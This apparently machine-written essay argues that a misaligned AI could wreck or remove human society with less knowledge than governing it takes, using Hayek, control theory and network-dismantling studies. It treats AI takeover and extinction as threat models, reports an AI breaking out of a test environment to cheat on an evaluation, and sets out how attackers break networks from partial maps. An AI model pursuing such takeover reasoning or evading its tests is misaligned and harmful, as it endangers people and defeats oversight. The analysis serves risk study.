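# Why destroying or removing human society needs less knowledge than running it

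## The claim and what it is meant to answer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) specifies that this agency can block any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could stop. A singleton need not closely manage what lies beneath it. Bostrom imagines a machine that people would hardly notice from day to day, because it enforces a few background conditions and leaves the rest alone. According to the wiki entry *Singleton* on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, a singleton need not support a civilization at all, and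 may obliterate the existing one on coming to power.

An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers intended. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by the security professionals' association ASIS International, also calls an AI misaligned if its goals conflict with the intentions of users or society.

Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, traces such goals to training by trial and error. Human judges reward the answers they think are good, and sometimes they are wrong. When they are, a system that has learned to say whatever the judge will believe scores better than one that has learned to answer honestly. It scores just as well when the judge is right, so in the long run the training favours pleasing the judge over honesty. The system needs no malice to have an "aim" in Karnofsky's sense. It aims as a chess program aims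 for checkmate, by picking the moves that fit a plan leading there. But being impossible to switch off and controlling the world help with almost any ambitious aim.

The usual account of how a misaligned AI would suddenly become a singleton starts with AI automating AI research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others, sets out the steps. Only thousands of people now do frontier AI research. AI systems able to do that work could run as parallel copies, equivalent to millions more researchers, and could help build better successors, which would speed up the research again. Years of progress might then fit into months or less, and a modest lead over competitors could become a decisive one. Some of this research is already automated. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported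 in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Bostrom argues that an agency with a decisive lead could use it to stop everyone else from catching up. That agency might be the AI itself if people had lost oversight of the research by then.

Bostrom also explains why a bad singleton would be worse than a bad state. A ruinous government today falls behind its neighbours. Some of its people emigrate, other states may invade, and foreign inventions and examples reach those who stay. A singleton has no neighbours, so any limit on its misrule would have to come from inside its domain. Some writers think the world's complexity provides such a limit, because no single agent could run it.

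### Hayek's knowledge problem

That idea comes from an old debate about socialism, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) recount in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. Ludwig von Mises argued that without private ownership of the means of production, capital goods could have no genuine prices, so a central planner could not allocate them efficiently. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets itself. Friedrich Hayek denied that any board could have enough information.

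Hayek (1945) argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the facts a planner would have to start from are never "given" to a single mind. They exist only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces scattered among many people. Hayek grants that a panel of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but no panel knows the particular circumstances of time and place, such as which machine is partly idle, who has surplus stock, or which tramp steamer is about to sail half empty. These facts go out of date quickly. Statistics also lose them by lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and that difference may be exactly what matters for the decision.

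Running a society is difficult because circumstances change. If nothing unexpected happened, a detailed plan could work for years. In practice, goods keep flowing because people make new arrangements every day as they learn new things. For example, when one supplier fails to deliver, another steps in.

Hayek gives the example of tin becoming scarcer, either because a new use for it turns up or because one of its sources disappears. The price rises, and people who use tin use less of it and turn to substitutes, without needing to know what happened or where. Demand for the substitutes then rises, the people who use those economize too, and the adjustment spreads. Tens of thousands of people move in the right direction without an order from anyone, and perhaps only a handful of them know the cause. Hayek concedes that a single mind with all the information might just conceivably arrive at the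 same result, but no such mind exists.

Daron Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, stresses that Hayek's main concern was adaptation to change, which requires people to create information as well as use it. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* likewise calls it dangerously wrong to read Hayek's knowledge problem as one of slow communication that a fast enough computer would fix. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still think AI may weaken the problem by turning local know-how into data that a centre can own.

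Hayek's argument is about the task of making the best use of resources for ends whose relative importance only the individual members of society know. An agent indifferent to those ends doesn't have that task.

The tin example also counts against the view that wrecking an economy is easy. In one of its two cases, a source of supply is lost, and people adapt without instructions by replacing tin with other materials or moving what remains away from less important uses. The scattered knowledge that a planner cannot gather also lets people work around an attack.

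### The objection

*Fear Not Malevolent AI Robots*, an undated essay from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American think tank, states the objection most plainly. In the familiar story, AIs become godlike and either enslave or exterminate humanity. The essay argues that neither will happen, because nobody can capture and assess the information in countless millions of separate economic decisions. It relies on this one argument about running things to rule out AIs dominating people, driving them extinct and "tyrannically running the world".

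Dean Ball makes a more careful case in *2023*, an essay published in 2026 despite its title. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, strongly suspects that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves within a decade, but doubts how much intelligence can do. Some processes allow no shortcut. Ball thinks no mind, given a map of a dry planet that is about to get rain, could work out exactly where the rivers will lie in fifty years any faster than the rain would carve them. Economies are also complex systems, and people learn about such systems largely by experiment, which takes time and often money. Some knowledge can't be written down. No single employee of the chipmaker TSMC knows everything the firm collectively knows, which Ball presents as a restatement of Hayek's point. Ball concludes that even a misaligned AI with no AI-specific safeguards in its way would fail to "eradicate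 or enslave" humanity, because taking over the world involves too many steps that need capital, hidden knowledge and dealings with unpredictable systems, and too many of those steps run into human oversight.

Ball doubts both that an AI could govern the world and that it could get into a position to do so. The claim that destroying a society takes less knowledge than running it responds to the first doubt. It does little to answer the second, since an AI that set out to remove people would still need capital and secret information, and would have to get past human overseers. *what if superintelligence is just weak*, a 2026 response posted on LessWrong, addresses the second doubt by arguing that an AI would not have to be omniscient, only better than the people opposing it. A commenter on the post adds that Ball's argument, if it worked, would also show that humans cannot cause human extinction.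 That seems too quick, because Ball relies on a combination of obstacles, and some of them, especially human oversight, hinder an AI more than they hinder a government.

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) raises a different kind of difficulty. It argues that any would-be singleton would split into warring factions once no outside enemy held it together. The ease of destroying society doesn't answer this objection. But the essay allows that minds and states hold together while they pursue narrow actions against outside resistance, and removing humanity could be such an action.

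### The reply in premises

The thought behind the reply is ancient. In *Pythian 4*, an ode of 462 BCE for the king of Cyrene, Pindar wrote that even weak men can easily shake a city to its foundations, while setting it back in its place is a hard struggle. Applied to a misaligned AI, the argument goes:

1. Running a society well takes knowledge that lies scattered among its members and keeps changing, so no single agent can hold it.
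2. Wrecking a society, or removing the people in it, takes far less of that knowledge.
3. A misaligned AI need not want society to work.
4. So the cost of administering a society does not protect people from such an AI.

The conclusion rules out only one of the things that might keep people safe. It does not imply that an AI could seize power, or that it would try.

Premise 1 is borrowed from Hayek. If it were false and one AI could run the world, the objection would fail even without the other premises. The reply therefore depends on premises 2 and 3.

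Premise 3 requires only that the AI's goals not depend on people doing well. The AI need not hate them. Human rulers have sometimes come close to having such goals. Acemoglu points out that the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s did not happen because Stalin failed to compute the right allocations. Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible.

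Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, rejects the premise in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026), arguing that computers have no goals beyond their instructions. He cites an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI had switched off the relevant safeguards and told the model to attempt advanced attacks, and after breaking out, the model simply finished the task and reported its results. This is some evidence against the idea that AI systems invent their own goals. It is weaker evidence against misalignment, because a system that pursues an assigned goal by means nobody wanted could do a great deal of harm without inventing a goal of its own.

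A practical worry about premise 3 seems more serious. AI systems run on electricity and chips, so as long as people supply these, an AI has a reason to keep at least part of society working, whatever its goals.

Kaplan also disputes premise 2, or at least the intuition behind it. Kaplan suggests that the prediction becomes much more plausible if we replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity", since an AI that can design a deadly virus can also help design the vaccine. That may well be right about the balance of good and harm from the technology, but it doesn't address whether destroying a society takes less knowledge than running it. The vaccine example does show that how hard it is to destroy something depends on who is repairing it and with what tools.

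### Four aims and three costs

Premise 2 is several claims, because "destroy" covers aims with very different requirements. So does "defeat", which Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* defines as a situation in which people "could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". An AI that enslaved people would have to keep supervising them, whereas one that killed them would not.

To run a society, or administer it, is to keep it working well by continual decisions about production, supply and order. An AI with no interest in doing that could have any of four other aims:

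- to disrupt the society, which means stopping it from working for a time, after which it may repair itself;
- to collapse it, which means causing a breakdown from which it does not recover without outside help;
- to remove it, which means ending human activity altogether, by killing people or by leaving them no means to act;
- to tolerate whatever is left, which means leaving people alive and unmanaged.

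Success at one of these is poor evidence about the others. A city that loses power for a week has suffered a disruption but still has most of what it needs to recover. A collapse leaves survivors, possibly a great many. Removal is incomplete while anyone remains who can act. Toleration requires no administration, but it leaves people free to build a second powerful AI that could challenge the first. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares says he thinks removing people sounds easier than monitoring them closely enough to prevent that.

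The information, coordination and force that an aim requires should also be distinguished. Information is what the agent has to know about the system, including how often it must check again. Coordination is how many separate actions have to fit together, and how closely they must be timed. Force is the energy, machinery and labour needed to carry out the actions and overcome resistance. Hayek's argument is about information and, through information, about coordination. It has no bearing on force. An aim could therefore require little information but a prohibitive amount of force. The reply to Hayek's followers would then succeed, but the need for force, which Hayek never discussed, would still give people some protection.

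### What each kind of evidence can test

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, can make premises 1 and 2 exact. It lets one calculate how much information a controller needs to hold an unstable system steady, and compare that with how much is needed to make the system fail. The theorems don't establish whether a society resembles the systems they describe. Simulated attacks on networks test premise 2 for disruption, and the experimenter can vary how much the attacker knows. Wartime campaigns against enemy economies show whether disruption turns into collapse once people start finding substitutes for what they have lost, which a simulation may leave out.

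Some regimes destroyed an existing order and then tried to govern, so their records can be used to compare how the same people handled both tasks. The comparison is imperfect because those regimes wanted something left to rule. Campaigns to eradicate species and diseases provide evidence about removal, especially about how hard it is to find the last few survivors. Trials that put today's AI systems in charge of something test premise 1.

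Humanity has never been removed, so the evidence on that part of premise 2 is limited to expert analysis and whatever carries over from smaller cases. The evidence on premise 3 is also indirect. It comes from how AI systems turn out after training and from working out what an AI without people would still have to keep running for itself.

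## What control theory says about breaking, resetting and running a system

Control theory studies how to steer systems, and part of it measures how much a controller has to know about a system to change it in a particular way. The measure is entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A switch that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of one bit, because the answer to one yes-or-no question settles where it is. A switch that is off nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since someone who guesses "off" will usually be right. In general, if a system X can be in various states x with probabilities p(x), its entropy is

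H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The entropies of independent systems add up, so 1,000 independent switches, each equally likely to be on or off, have a total entropy of 1,000 bits. A system in a known state has an entropy of zero.

Controlling a system usually means narrowing the range of states it can end up in, which lowers its entropy. A thermostat, for example, brings a room close to 20 degrees from a wide range of starting temperatures. We can then ask how far a controller can lower a system's entropy, and how much information it needs to do so.

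### Touchette and Lloyd's theorem

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), compared two kinds of controller. An open-loop controller chooses its action without looking at the system, in the way that a hand brake works the same whatever the car is doing. A closed-loop controller measures the system first and picks an action to suit. They proved that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

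Here X is the state of the system before the action, and C is the action the controller picks. The term on the left is the amount by which a closed-loop controller lowers the system's entropy, or the uncertainty before the action minus the uncertainty after it. I(X;C) is the mutual information between state and action, which is the number of bits of information the action provides about the state. It is zero for a controller that acts without observing the state. ΔH_open is the most that any such blind action could lower the entropy, starting from whichever mixture of states suits that action best. Each bit the controller gathers therefore allows at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond this blind maximum.

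*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, gives a proof that is easy to follow in words. Suppose the occasions on which the controller acts are grouped by the action it chose. Within a group the controller always does the same thing, so it is in effect acting blind, but on a system whose uncertainty its measurement has already reduced. The measurement removed I(X;C) bits on average, and the action can remove at most ΔH_open more. Recombining the groups can only add uncertainty. The sum of these two amounts is therefore a ceiling on the total reduction, and a controller can easily fall short of it by ignoring what it has measured.

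The main example is a single switch, which the controller can either leave alone or flip. If the switch's position is unknown, it is still unknown after a flip, so acting without a sensor cannot reduce the entropy (ΔH_open is zero). To make sure the switch ends up off, the controller has to measure its position. If both positions are equally likely, this takes one bit of information, and using it lowers the entropy by one bit. With a sensor that misreads the switch one time in ten, the controller gains only about 0.53 bits, and the switch ends up on one time in ten.

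If the controller can also force the switch off, ΔH_open becomes one bit, and looking first would add nothing. Touchette and Lloyd point out that forcing the switch off needs no information, because both positions lead to the same result. They classify actions by their effect on the possible states. Flipping the switch is one-to-one because it keeps different starting states different, while forcing it off is many-to-one because it merges them. An action with an unpredictable result, such as spinning a dial and letting it stop anywhere, is one-to-many and can raise the entropy.

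Merging states takes energy. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (Cao and Feito, 2012) sets out Landauer's principle, which is that erasing one bit at absolute temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Forcing a switch off erases the record of where it was. Checking its position first does not avoid this energy use in the long run, since the controller has to erase its own record of the readings before it can start another round. But at room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, while lifting an apple by a metre takes about one joule, so this limit is much too low to protect anyone. If the need for force does protect people, it will be because real actions take machinery, energy and reach.

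### A thousand switches

Suppose a machine works only when each of the 1,000 switches on its control board is in the right position. A controller might want to scramble the board, reset it or keep the machine running.

The controller can scramble the board by setting each switch with a coin toss. This requires no information about the switches' current or correct settings, and the chance of producing the correct pattern is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If the machine was working beforehand, flipping any one switch would also stop it.

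Most real systems tolerate some faults. Suppose the machine keeps working with up to 100 switches in the wrong position. Flipping 100 switches at random then achieves nothing, but setting all 1,000 by coin toss would still almost certainly stop the machine, with a chance below one in 10¹⁶⁰ that it keeps working. The attacker therefore has to touch more switches but doesn't have to know more about the machine, although an attacker who knew which switches mattered most might need to touch fewer.

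To reset the board, the controller forces every switch off. This can lower the entropy by as much as 1,000 bits without any information about the board. But the controller has to push every switch, because it doesn't know which ones are already off. Reading the whole board first would reduce the force needed, because the controller would have to push only about 500 switches.

A reset doesn't have to be destructive. A controller that knows the right pattern can force every switch into its correct position, again without looking at the board. So if the right pattern never changed, restoring the machine would take no more information about the board's current state than wrecking it does. A board that is all off has the same entropy as one that is set exactly right.

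The difference appears once the right pattern starts to change. Suppose that every second an outside event reverses the correct position of one randomly chosen switch. To keep every switch right, the controller has to learn which one changed, and identifying one of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Being able to force switches doesn't help, because the controller doesn't know which way to force them. It needs about 10 bits every second, or some 860,000 bits a day, for as long as the machine runs. If it stops getting this information, more than 100 switches will probably be wrong within about two minutes, and after an hour the pattern will be roughly as wrong as if the switches had been set by coin tosses. Hayek stressed this feature of economies when he argued that the problem lies in adapting to change.

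Touchette and Lloyd found the same kind of requirement in an unstable system. They used the logistic map, a one-line equation that takes a number between 0 and 1 and produces the next one. At some settings the numbers jump about chaotically, and any small uncertainty about them grows over successive steps. In one simulation, it grew by about 0.59 bits per step, so a controller had to gather at least about that much information at every step to keep the number near its target. They turned the controller on at step 50, and it held the number steady until they turned it off at step 150, when the jumping started again at once.

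The information also has to be new. Cao and Feito show that when a controller acts on a system repeatedly, only information it did not already have lowers the entropy further. For example, a planner learns nothing from receiving the same report a second time.

### When switches flip back

Suppose the controller has forced all 1,000 switches off and wants them to stay off, but one flips back on by itself. The controller knows that one has flipped but not which one. It can find the switch, which takes about 10 bits of information, or push all 1,000 again without looking.

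If one switch flips back on every hour, the controller has to either gather about 240 bits of information a day or make 24,000 pushes a day. Resetting the board once a day would take only 1,000 pushes, but as many as 24 switches might be on in the meantime. Either way, a single blind reset is no longer enough. Similarly, anyone attacking a system that repairs itself has to keep gathering information or using force for as long as the repairs continue.

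An attacker needs no information to flip a random switch on a working board, but a central repairer needs about 10 bits to find which one was flipped. If each switch has a person beside it who knows its correct position, nobody has to search the board, because each person only has to check one switch. In the same way, the scattered knowledge that Hayek described can make a society hard to keep broken from the centre.

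### Requisite variety

An older principle relates the difficulty of running a system to the number of different responses it requires. W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, called it the law of requisite variety. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (Gershenson, 2014) illustrates it with an industrial robot that installs four types of screw. The robot must be able to distinguish at least four situations and act differently in each. If the factory adds two more types, the robot must be able to handle six.

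The law applies when different situations need different responses. Installing the six types of screws needs different responses, but one sweep of the arm clears them all off the bench. The sweep is a many-to-one action, so it doesn't need the varied responses the law requires, just as many-to-one actions don't need information in Touchette and Lloyd's theorem.

The law of requisite variety specifies how much variety a controller needs, but it doesn't prove that no single agent could have enough to run a society. Gershenson describes traffic lights that adjust to the vehicles around them and come close to the theoretical optimum at every density of traffic, without a central planner having to predict the traffic. An AI that ran as very many copies, each watching its own part of the world, might find the necessary variety in a similar way. The law casts doubt on whether a planner with a few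 instruments and slow reports could run a society, but it is much less clear that it casts doubt on whether a large network of such copies could.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, apply requisite variety to people and AI. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. For them, a controller's variety includes its physical power, how often it can intervene and the quality of its decisions. On this account, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If an AI disrupts something people rely on to get what they want, such as the food supply, they lose control of it even if nobody else is running it.

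### Does a good regulator need a model?

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) makes the claim in its title, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* describes as a stronger version of requisite variety. If that claim were fully true, anything that ran a society well would have to contain a model of that society, and a theorem would support premise 1, that no single agent can hold the knowledge needed to run a society.

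Conant and Ashby's example of regulation is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The angle of the bird's flight, the wind and the light all vary, and the hunter has to respond to them so that the outcome is still a hit. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by shifting towards one of them, so it is not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to any one event must therefore all have the same outcome, and using only one of them would work just as well. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has one fixed response to each event in the system. Conant and Ashby count this matching of responses to events as a model of the system, and conclude that good regulation requires building a model. They add that a system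 whose statistics change over time needs a model that changes with it.

Conant and Ashby's proof shows less than their title claims. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that the proof shows only that some good regulators are models, namely those that are no more complicated than they need to be. Conant and Ashby admit this. Their definition of a model is also very weak. A controller that always forces a switch off, whatever position it was in, satisfies the definition because its response to each event is fixed, even though its behaviour reflects nothing about the switch.

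Virgo and colleagues repair the theorem by redefining "regulator" and "model". They start with a "good set" of states, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. An agent is a good regulator if, from some states in the good set, the agent and its environment will interact without ever leaving it. They prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, at least in systems that move in discrete steps and without randomness. These beliefs change consistently with what the agent senses, and they always imply that its goal is being met. But the model now depends partly on the observer's interpretation, and it may be trivial.

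Virgo and colleagues illustrate this with a doorstop. It keeps a door open, so it is a good regulator, and one can interpret it as believing that the door is in a state in which it will stay open. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the belief never changes, and there is little reason to take it seriously. A detective is at the other extreme, because the detective's beliefs change with every clue and solving the case depends on those changes. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers of regulators must always begin by building a model.

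Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, also observes that the original theorem holds only in limited settings, and repairs it differently. Ruffini measures how much shorter the shortest possible description of a system's output becomes when the system is regulated. A larger reduction is stronger evidence that the regulator and the system share information. This version needs no probabilities and works for a single sequence of events, so it suits a society better, since each society's history happens only once.

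None of these theorems shows that running a society requires a detailed model of it. The example of the board whose right pattern keeps changing supports Premise 1 better. Its controller needs a steady flow of information because the changes are unpredictable and each requires a particular response. Hayek's examples are better evidence of whether society is like that board than the mathematics of regulation is.

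### From switches to societies

A controller that can reset the board "without information" doesn't need to know the board's current state. *Proof Explained*, an online walkthrough of Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, points out that the theorem doesn't count knowledge of how the system works. The controller still has to know that pushing a switch turns it off, and it must already have a way to push it. An AI that wanted to remove people would need an action that worked on nearly everyone, wherever they were and whatever they were doing. Developing one might take a great deal of science and experiment, and Dean Ball's doubts about the limits of intelligence apply to that work.

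So the theorem supports premise 2 only in part. Wrecking a society can take much less knowledge of its current, scattered circumstances than running it does, but the total knowledge needed might still be large. Unlike knowledge of current circumstances, knowledge of how things work stays true, and Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might hold it. If destruction mostly needs this kind of knowledge, the knowledge problem doesn't prevent it, though the difficulty of the research might.

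The number of bits a controller needs is also a poor measure of how hard they are to get. Finding one stray switch among 1,000 takes 10 questions if each question can cover half of the switches that remain. On average, a controller that can only check them one at a time will need about 500 checks, and the first will give it about 0.01 bits. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. Identifying the square kilometre that holds the last survivor would take only about 27 bits, but getting those bits could mean searching the whole planet.

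Unlike switches, people also try not to be found. The figure of 10 bits assumes that every switch is equally likely to flip back, but people choose where and when to act, and can give an attacker's sensors false readings. *Proof Explained* includes a game in which this kind of hostility changes the calculation. The system is a string of five binary digits. If the controller guesses the string correctly, it resets to 00000. Otherwise it jumps at random to any string except 00000. Suppose the controller has narrowed the string down to two equally likely candidates, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. Guessing now would be wrong half the time and would raise the entropy to about 3.5 bits. If the controller learns the missing bit before guessing, the entropy falls to zero. Acting blindly against a target that scatters after a miss can therefore be worse than doing nothing, whereas a blind push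 on the board of switches never did any harm.

Keeping the number of people at zero after a removal also fits Virgo and colleagues' definition of regulation, with "nobody is alive" as the good set. If everyone is dead, the world stays in that set and the AI has nothing more to do, since new people come only from living ones. But if a small group has survived somewhere and can have children, the world will drift away from the goal. The AI then has to keep looking for survivors, or keep applying force everywhere, until nobody is left. It may have trouble telling when that is, as has happened in efforts to eradicate diseases and pests.

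Removal in the broader sense also includes leaving people alive with no means to act. Unlike extinction, this outcome does not sustain itself. People can make tools again and teach each other what they know, so an AI that chose this course would have to keep watching them or keep destroying what they build.

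## Simulated attacks on networks

The machine with 1,000 switches stopped working when enough of them were wrong, no matter which ones. In most real systems, some parts matter much more than others, so an attacker who knows which ones can do the same damage with less force. Network scientists have measured how much this knowledge helps by simulating attacks on networks and varying what the attacker knows.

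A network consists of nodes, such as people, computers or firms, and the links between them, such as friendships, cables or deliveries. A hub is a node with many more links than most. Two nodes belong to the same connected cluster if a chain of links joins them, and in an intact network one cluster usually contains nearly all the nodes. When a simulated attacker removes a node, its links go too, which may cut other nodes off. Researchers usually measure the damage by the size of the largest connected cluster that remains. Epidemiologists do the same calculation for vaccination, where "removing" people means making them immune, and breaking up the network stops a disease from spreading.

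### Random loss and targeted loss

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first, pairs of nodes were linked at random, so most nodes had about four links. The second grew one node at a time, and new nodes were more likely to attach to nodes that already had many links. This produced a few hubs and many nodes with only a few links.

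They then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the best connected. The distance between two nodes is the number of links on the shortest path between them. In the network with hubs, removing a random 5% of nodes did not change the average distance, but removing the best-connected 5% doubled it. That network broke into small pieces after they had removed about 18% of its nodes, best-connected first. In the network without hubs, the order of removal made no substantial difference to the average distance.

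A formula explains why hubs protect a network against random loss. For networks that are random apart from how many links each node has, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Network Topology Evaluation and Dismantling*, give the share of nodes that must survive random removal for a large cluster to remain:

p_c = ⟨k⟩ / (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)

Here ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links per node and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared number, which gives hubs a lot of weight. If pairs of nodes are linked at random and the average is four, p_c is 0.25, so the network holds together until it has lost 75% of its nodes. If instead 99% of nodes have three links and 1% have 103, the average is still four, but p_c falls to about 0.04, and the network can lose 96% of its nodes at random before it breaks up. But if an attacker first removes the hubs, which are only 1% of the nodes, a random loss of about a third of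 the remaining nodes is enough to break it up.

*NETBREAKER* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark, tested 30 attack methods on 185 networks with up to 1.69 million nodes. Each attack aimed to shrink the largest cluster to a tenth of the original network. Random removal had to take out a median of 77% of the nodes. This fell to 20% when nodes were removed in order of how many links they had, counted once at the start. An attacker who knows nothing about a network can therefore still break it up, but must remove about four times as many nodes as one who knows how many links each node has.

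Targeting the most-linked nodes helps an attacker much more when the network has hubs. Hu and colleagues simulated networks of 800 nodes with about eight links each, and set the stricter target of shrinking the largest cluster to 1%. In the network with hubs, this required removing 93% of the nodes at random, but only 48% when the most-linked nodes were removed first. In a "small-world" network, where nodes have similar numbers of links and mostly link to their neighbours, the figures were 89% and 84%. One well-known ranking, which scores nodes highly if their neighbours also score highly, did worse than random removal in the small-world network, requiring 92%.

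### Working from a faulty map

Real attackers rarely have an accurate list of the links. In *The Impact of Imperfect Information on Network Attack*, Melchionna, Caloca and colleagues (2014) built networks of 2,500 nodes with an average of four links per node. They made a faulty copy of each network by hiding a quarter of the true links and adding the same number of false ones. The simulated attacker repeatedly picked the node that looked most important on the faulty copy. The researchers removed that node from the true network as well and measured the largest cluster left in the true network.

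In networks with hubs, the errors made little difference because the hubs still stood out. If a hub has 200 links and an ordinary node has four, hiding a quarter of the links leaves them with about 150 and three, and the false links add about one to each. Melchionna and colleagues also tried hiding three quarters of the links and adding as many false ones as there had been true ones. The hub would then appear to have about 54 links and the ordinary node about five, and chance would almost never give the ordinary node more than 15. Even these errors had little effect until the largest cluster had shrunk to half the size of the network. They mattered more after that, presumably because the obvious hubs were gone. In networks without hubs, the errors hindered attackers more, and missing links hindered them much more than false ones.

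Random errors rarely hide a hub, but a defender might hide one on purpose. In *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks*, Xiao and Xiao simulated a 10,000-node network that fell apart after a fully informed attacker removed 14% of its nodes. If the attacker missed only the biggest hub, the figure rose to 21%. The network was even better protected when the attacker missed about 150 medium-sized hubs.

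Results from real data are also less favorable to the attacker. *Garbage in Garbage out* (2025) simulated interventions against criminal networks and found that they lost effectiveness almost in proportion to the amount of missing data, though centralized networks remained more vulnerable. The hubs in Melchionna and colleagues' model could have links to as many as half of all nodes, which may partly explain why their attackers coped so well.

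An attacker also doesn't need a map of the whole network. *Efficient network immunization under limited knowledge* (Liu, Sanhedrai and colleagues, 2020) models an attacker or vaccinator who looks at n randomly chosen nodes, removes the one with the most links, and repeats this with n new ones. When n is one, this is random removal. In networks without hubs, looking at about ten nodes at a time worked nearly as well as knowing the whole network. Networks with hubs required looking at somewhat more nodes at a time, on the order of the logarithm of the network's size.

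Removing 30% of the nodes this way, with ten observations per removal, takes about three observations for every node in the network. The total adds up, but the attacker never has to hold all that information at once. This matters for Hayek's argument that no single mind could hold all the facts a planner needs.

Xiao and Xiao also simulated attacks that spread from removed nodes to their neighbours, using only the neighbours' link counts. When the attackers pooled this information from all fronts and chose the best target, the attack was almost as efficient as one based on full information. It was much less effective when it simply moved from the last removed node to its best-connected neighbour. Pooling required more coordination, and a fixed rule came close without it, but only if the rule's setting suited the network.

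In *Immunization Strategies in Networks with Missing Data* (2020), Rosenblatt, Smith and colleagues found that vaccinating the people with the most known links worked best in most cases. Vaccinating acquaintances of randomly chosen people worked better only when a very large part of the data was missing. This method tends to reach people with many acquaintances, because they are more likely to know someone who was chosen.

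### Finding the smallest set

Finding the smallest set of nodes whose removal breaks up a network is much harder than finding its hubs. *Network dismantling* (Braunstein, Dall'Asta and colleagues, 2016) proves that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case in a practical amount of time. One difficulty is that the best set is not simply the nodes that matter most individually. For example, two hubs may hold the same region together, so removing one does little unless the other is removed too.

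NP-hardness offers little protection, because it concerns exact solutions to the worst cases, and an attacker doesn't need an exact solution or one that works in the worst case. For a random network with an average of 3.5 links per node, Braunstein and colleagues estimated that the smallest set of nodes whose removal would break up the network contains about 17.5% of the nodes, and their fast method found a set with 17.8%. According to *Collective-Influence-Guided Feedback-Vertex-Set Selection for Network Dismantling* (2026), competing methods routinely differ by a percentage point or two.

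In the recent benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the best methods that could handle nearly all the networks had to remove a median of about 11% of the nodes, compared with 20% for simple link counts. Two of them typically finished in under two seconds. Methods based on machine learning did not consistently beat older ones. One that uses a large language model took a median of 4,676 seconds, completed only 55% of the networks and removed 19.5% of the nodes, which is hardly better than counting links. Good computation can roughly halve the number of nodes an attacker must remove, but a cleverer attacker seems to have little left to gain.

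Even the best of these attacks leaves almost 90% of the nodes in place, though in small clusters. That may be enough to disrupt a society. An AI trying to remove people would have to reach all of them, and knowing who the hubs are wouldn't reduce how many people it had to reach.

### Connection and flow

The size of the largest cluster depends only on whether paths exist. Ghavasieh, Bertagnolli and De Domenico (2022), in *Dismantling the information flow in complex interconnected systems*, studied how well information still travels along those paths. They modelled information as spreading along links much as ink spreads through water, and measured how much nodes received from each other after different lengths of time.

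In simulated networks of 256 nodes, each with about 12 links, removing the best-connected nodes, or those that lie on the most shortest paths, usually harmed the flow of information no more than removing nodes at random, unless the attack was very large. So many links create many routes between any two nodes, and information that has time to spread also travels along the longer ones.

The result doesn't hold when links are sparse or when only short-range communication matters. In those cases, attacks guided by the network's shape did better than random ones. Ghavasieh and colleagues also ranked nodes in their own way, by how much removing each one reduces the diversity of routes, and attacks using this ranking did more damage than the others in almost every case. An attacker may therefore need to know how things move through a network as well as its shape.

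### Networks that depend on each other

A power network needs a communication network to control it, and the communication network needs power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks, A and B, in which each node depends on one partner in the other. When some nodes in A fail at random, their partners in B fail too. Any nodes in A that this cuts off from A's largest cluster also stop working, and so do their partners. These losses cut off more nodes in B, whose partners in A then fail, and the cascade continues until no more nodes fail.

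If both networks are random and have k links per node on average, the share P of nodes still working at the end satisfies

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

where p is the share that survived the initial loss. For a single network the equation is the same without the square. The square is there because a node now has to belong to the largest cluster in both networks.

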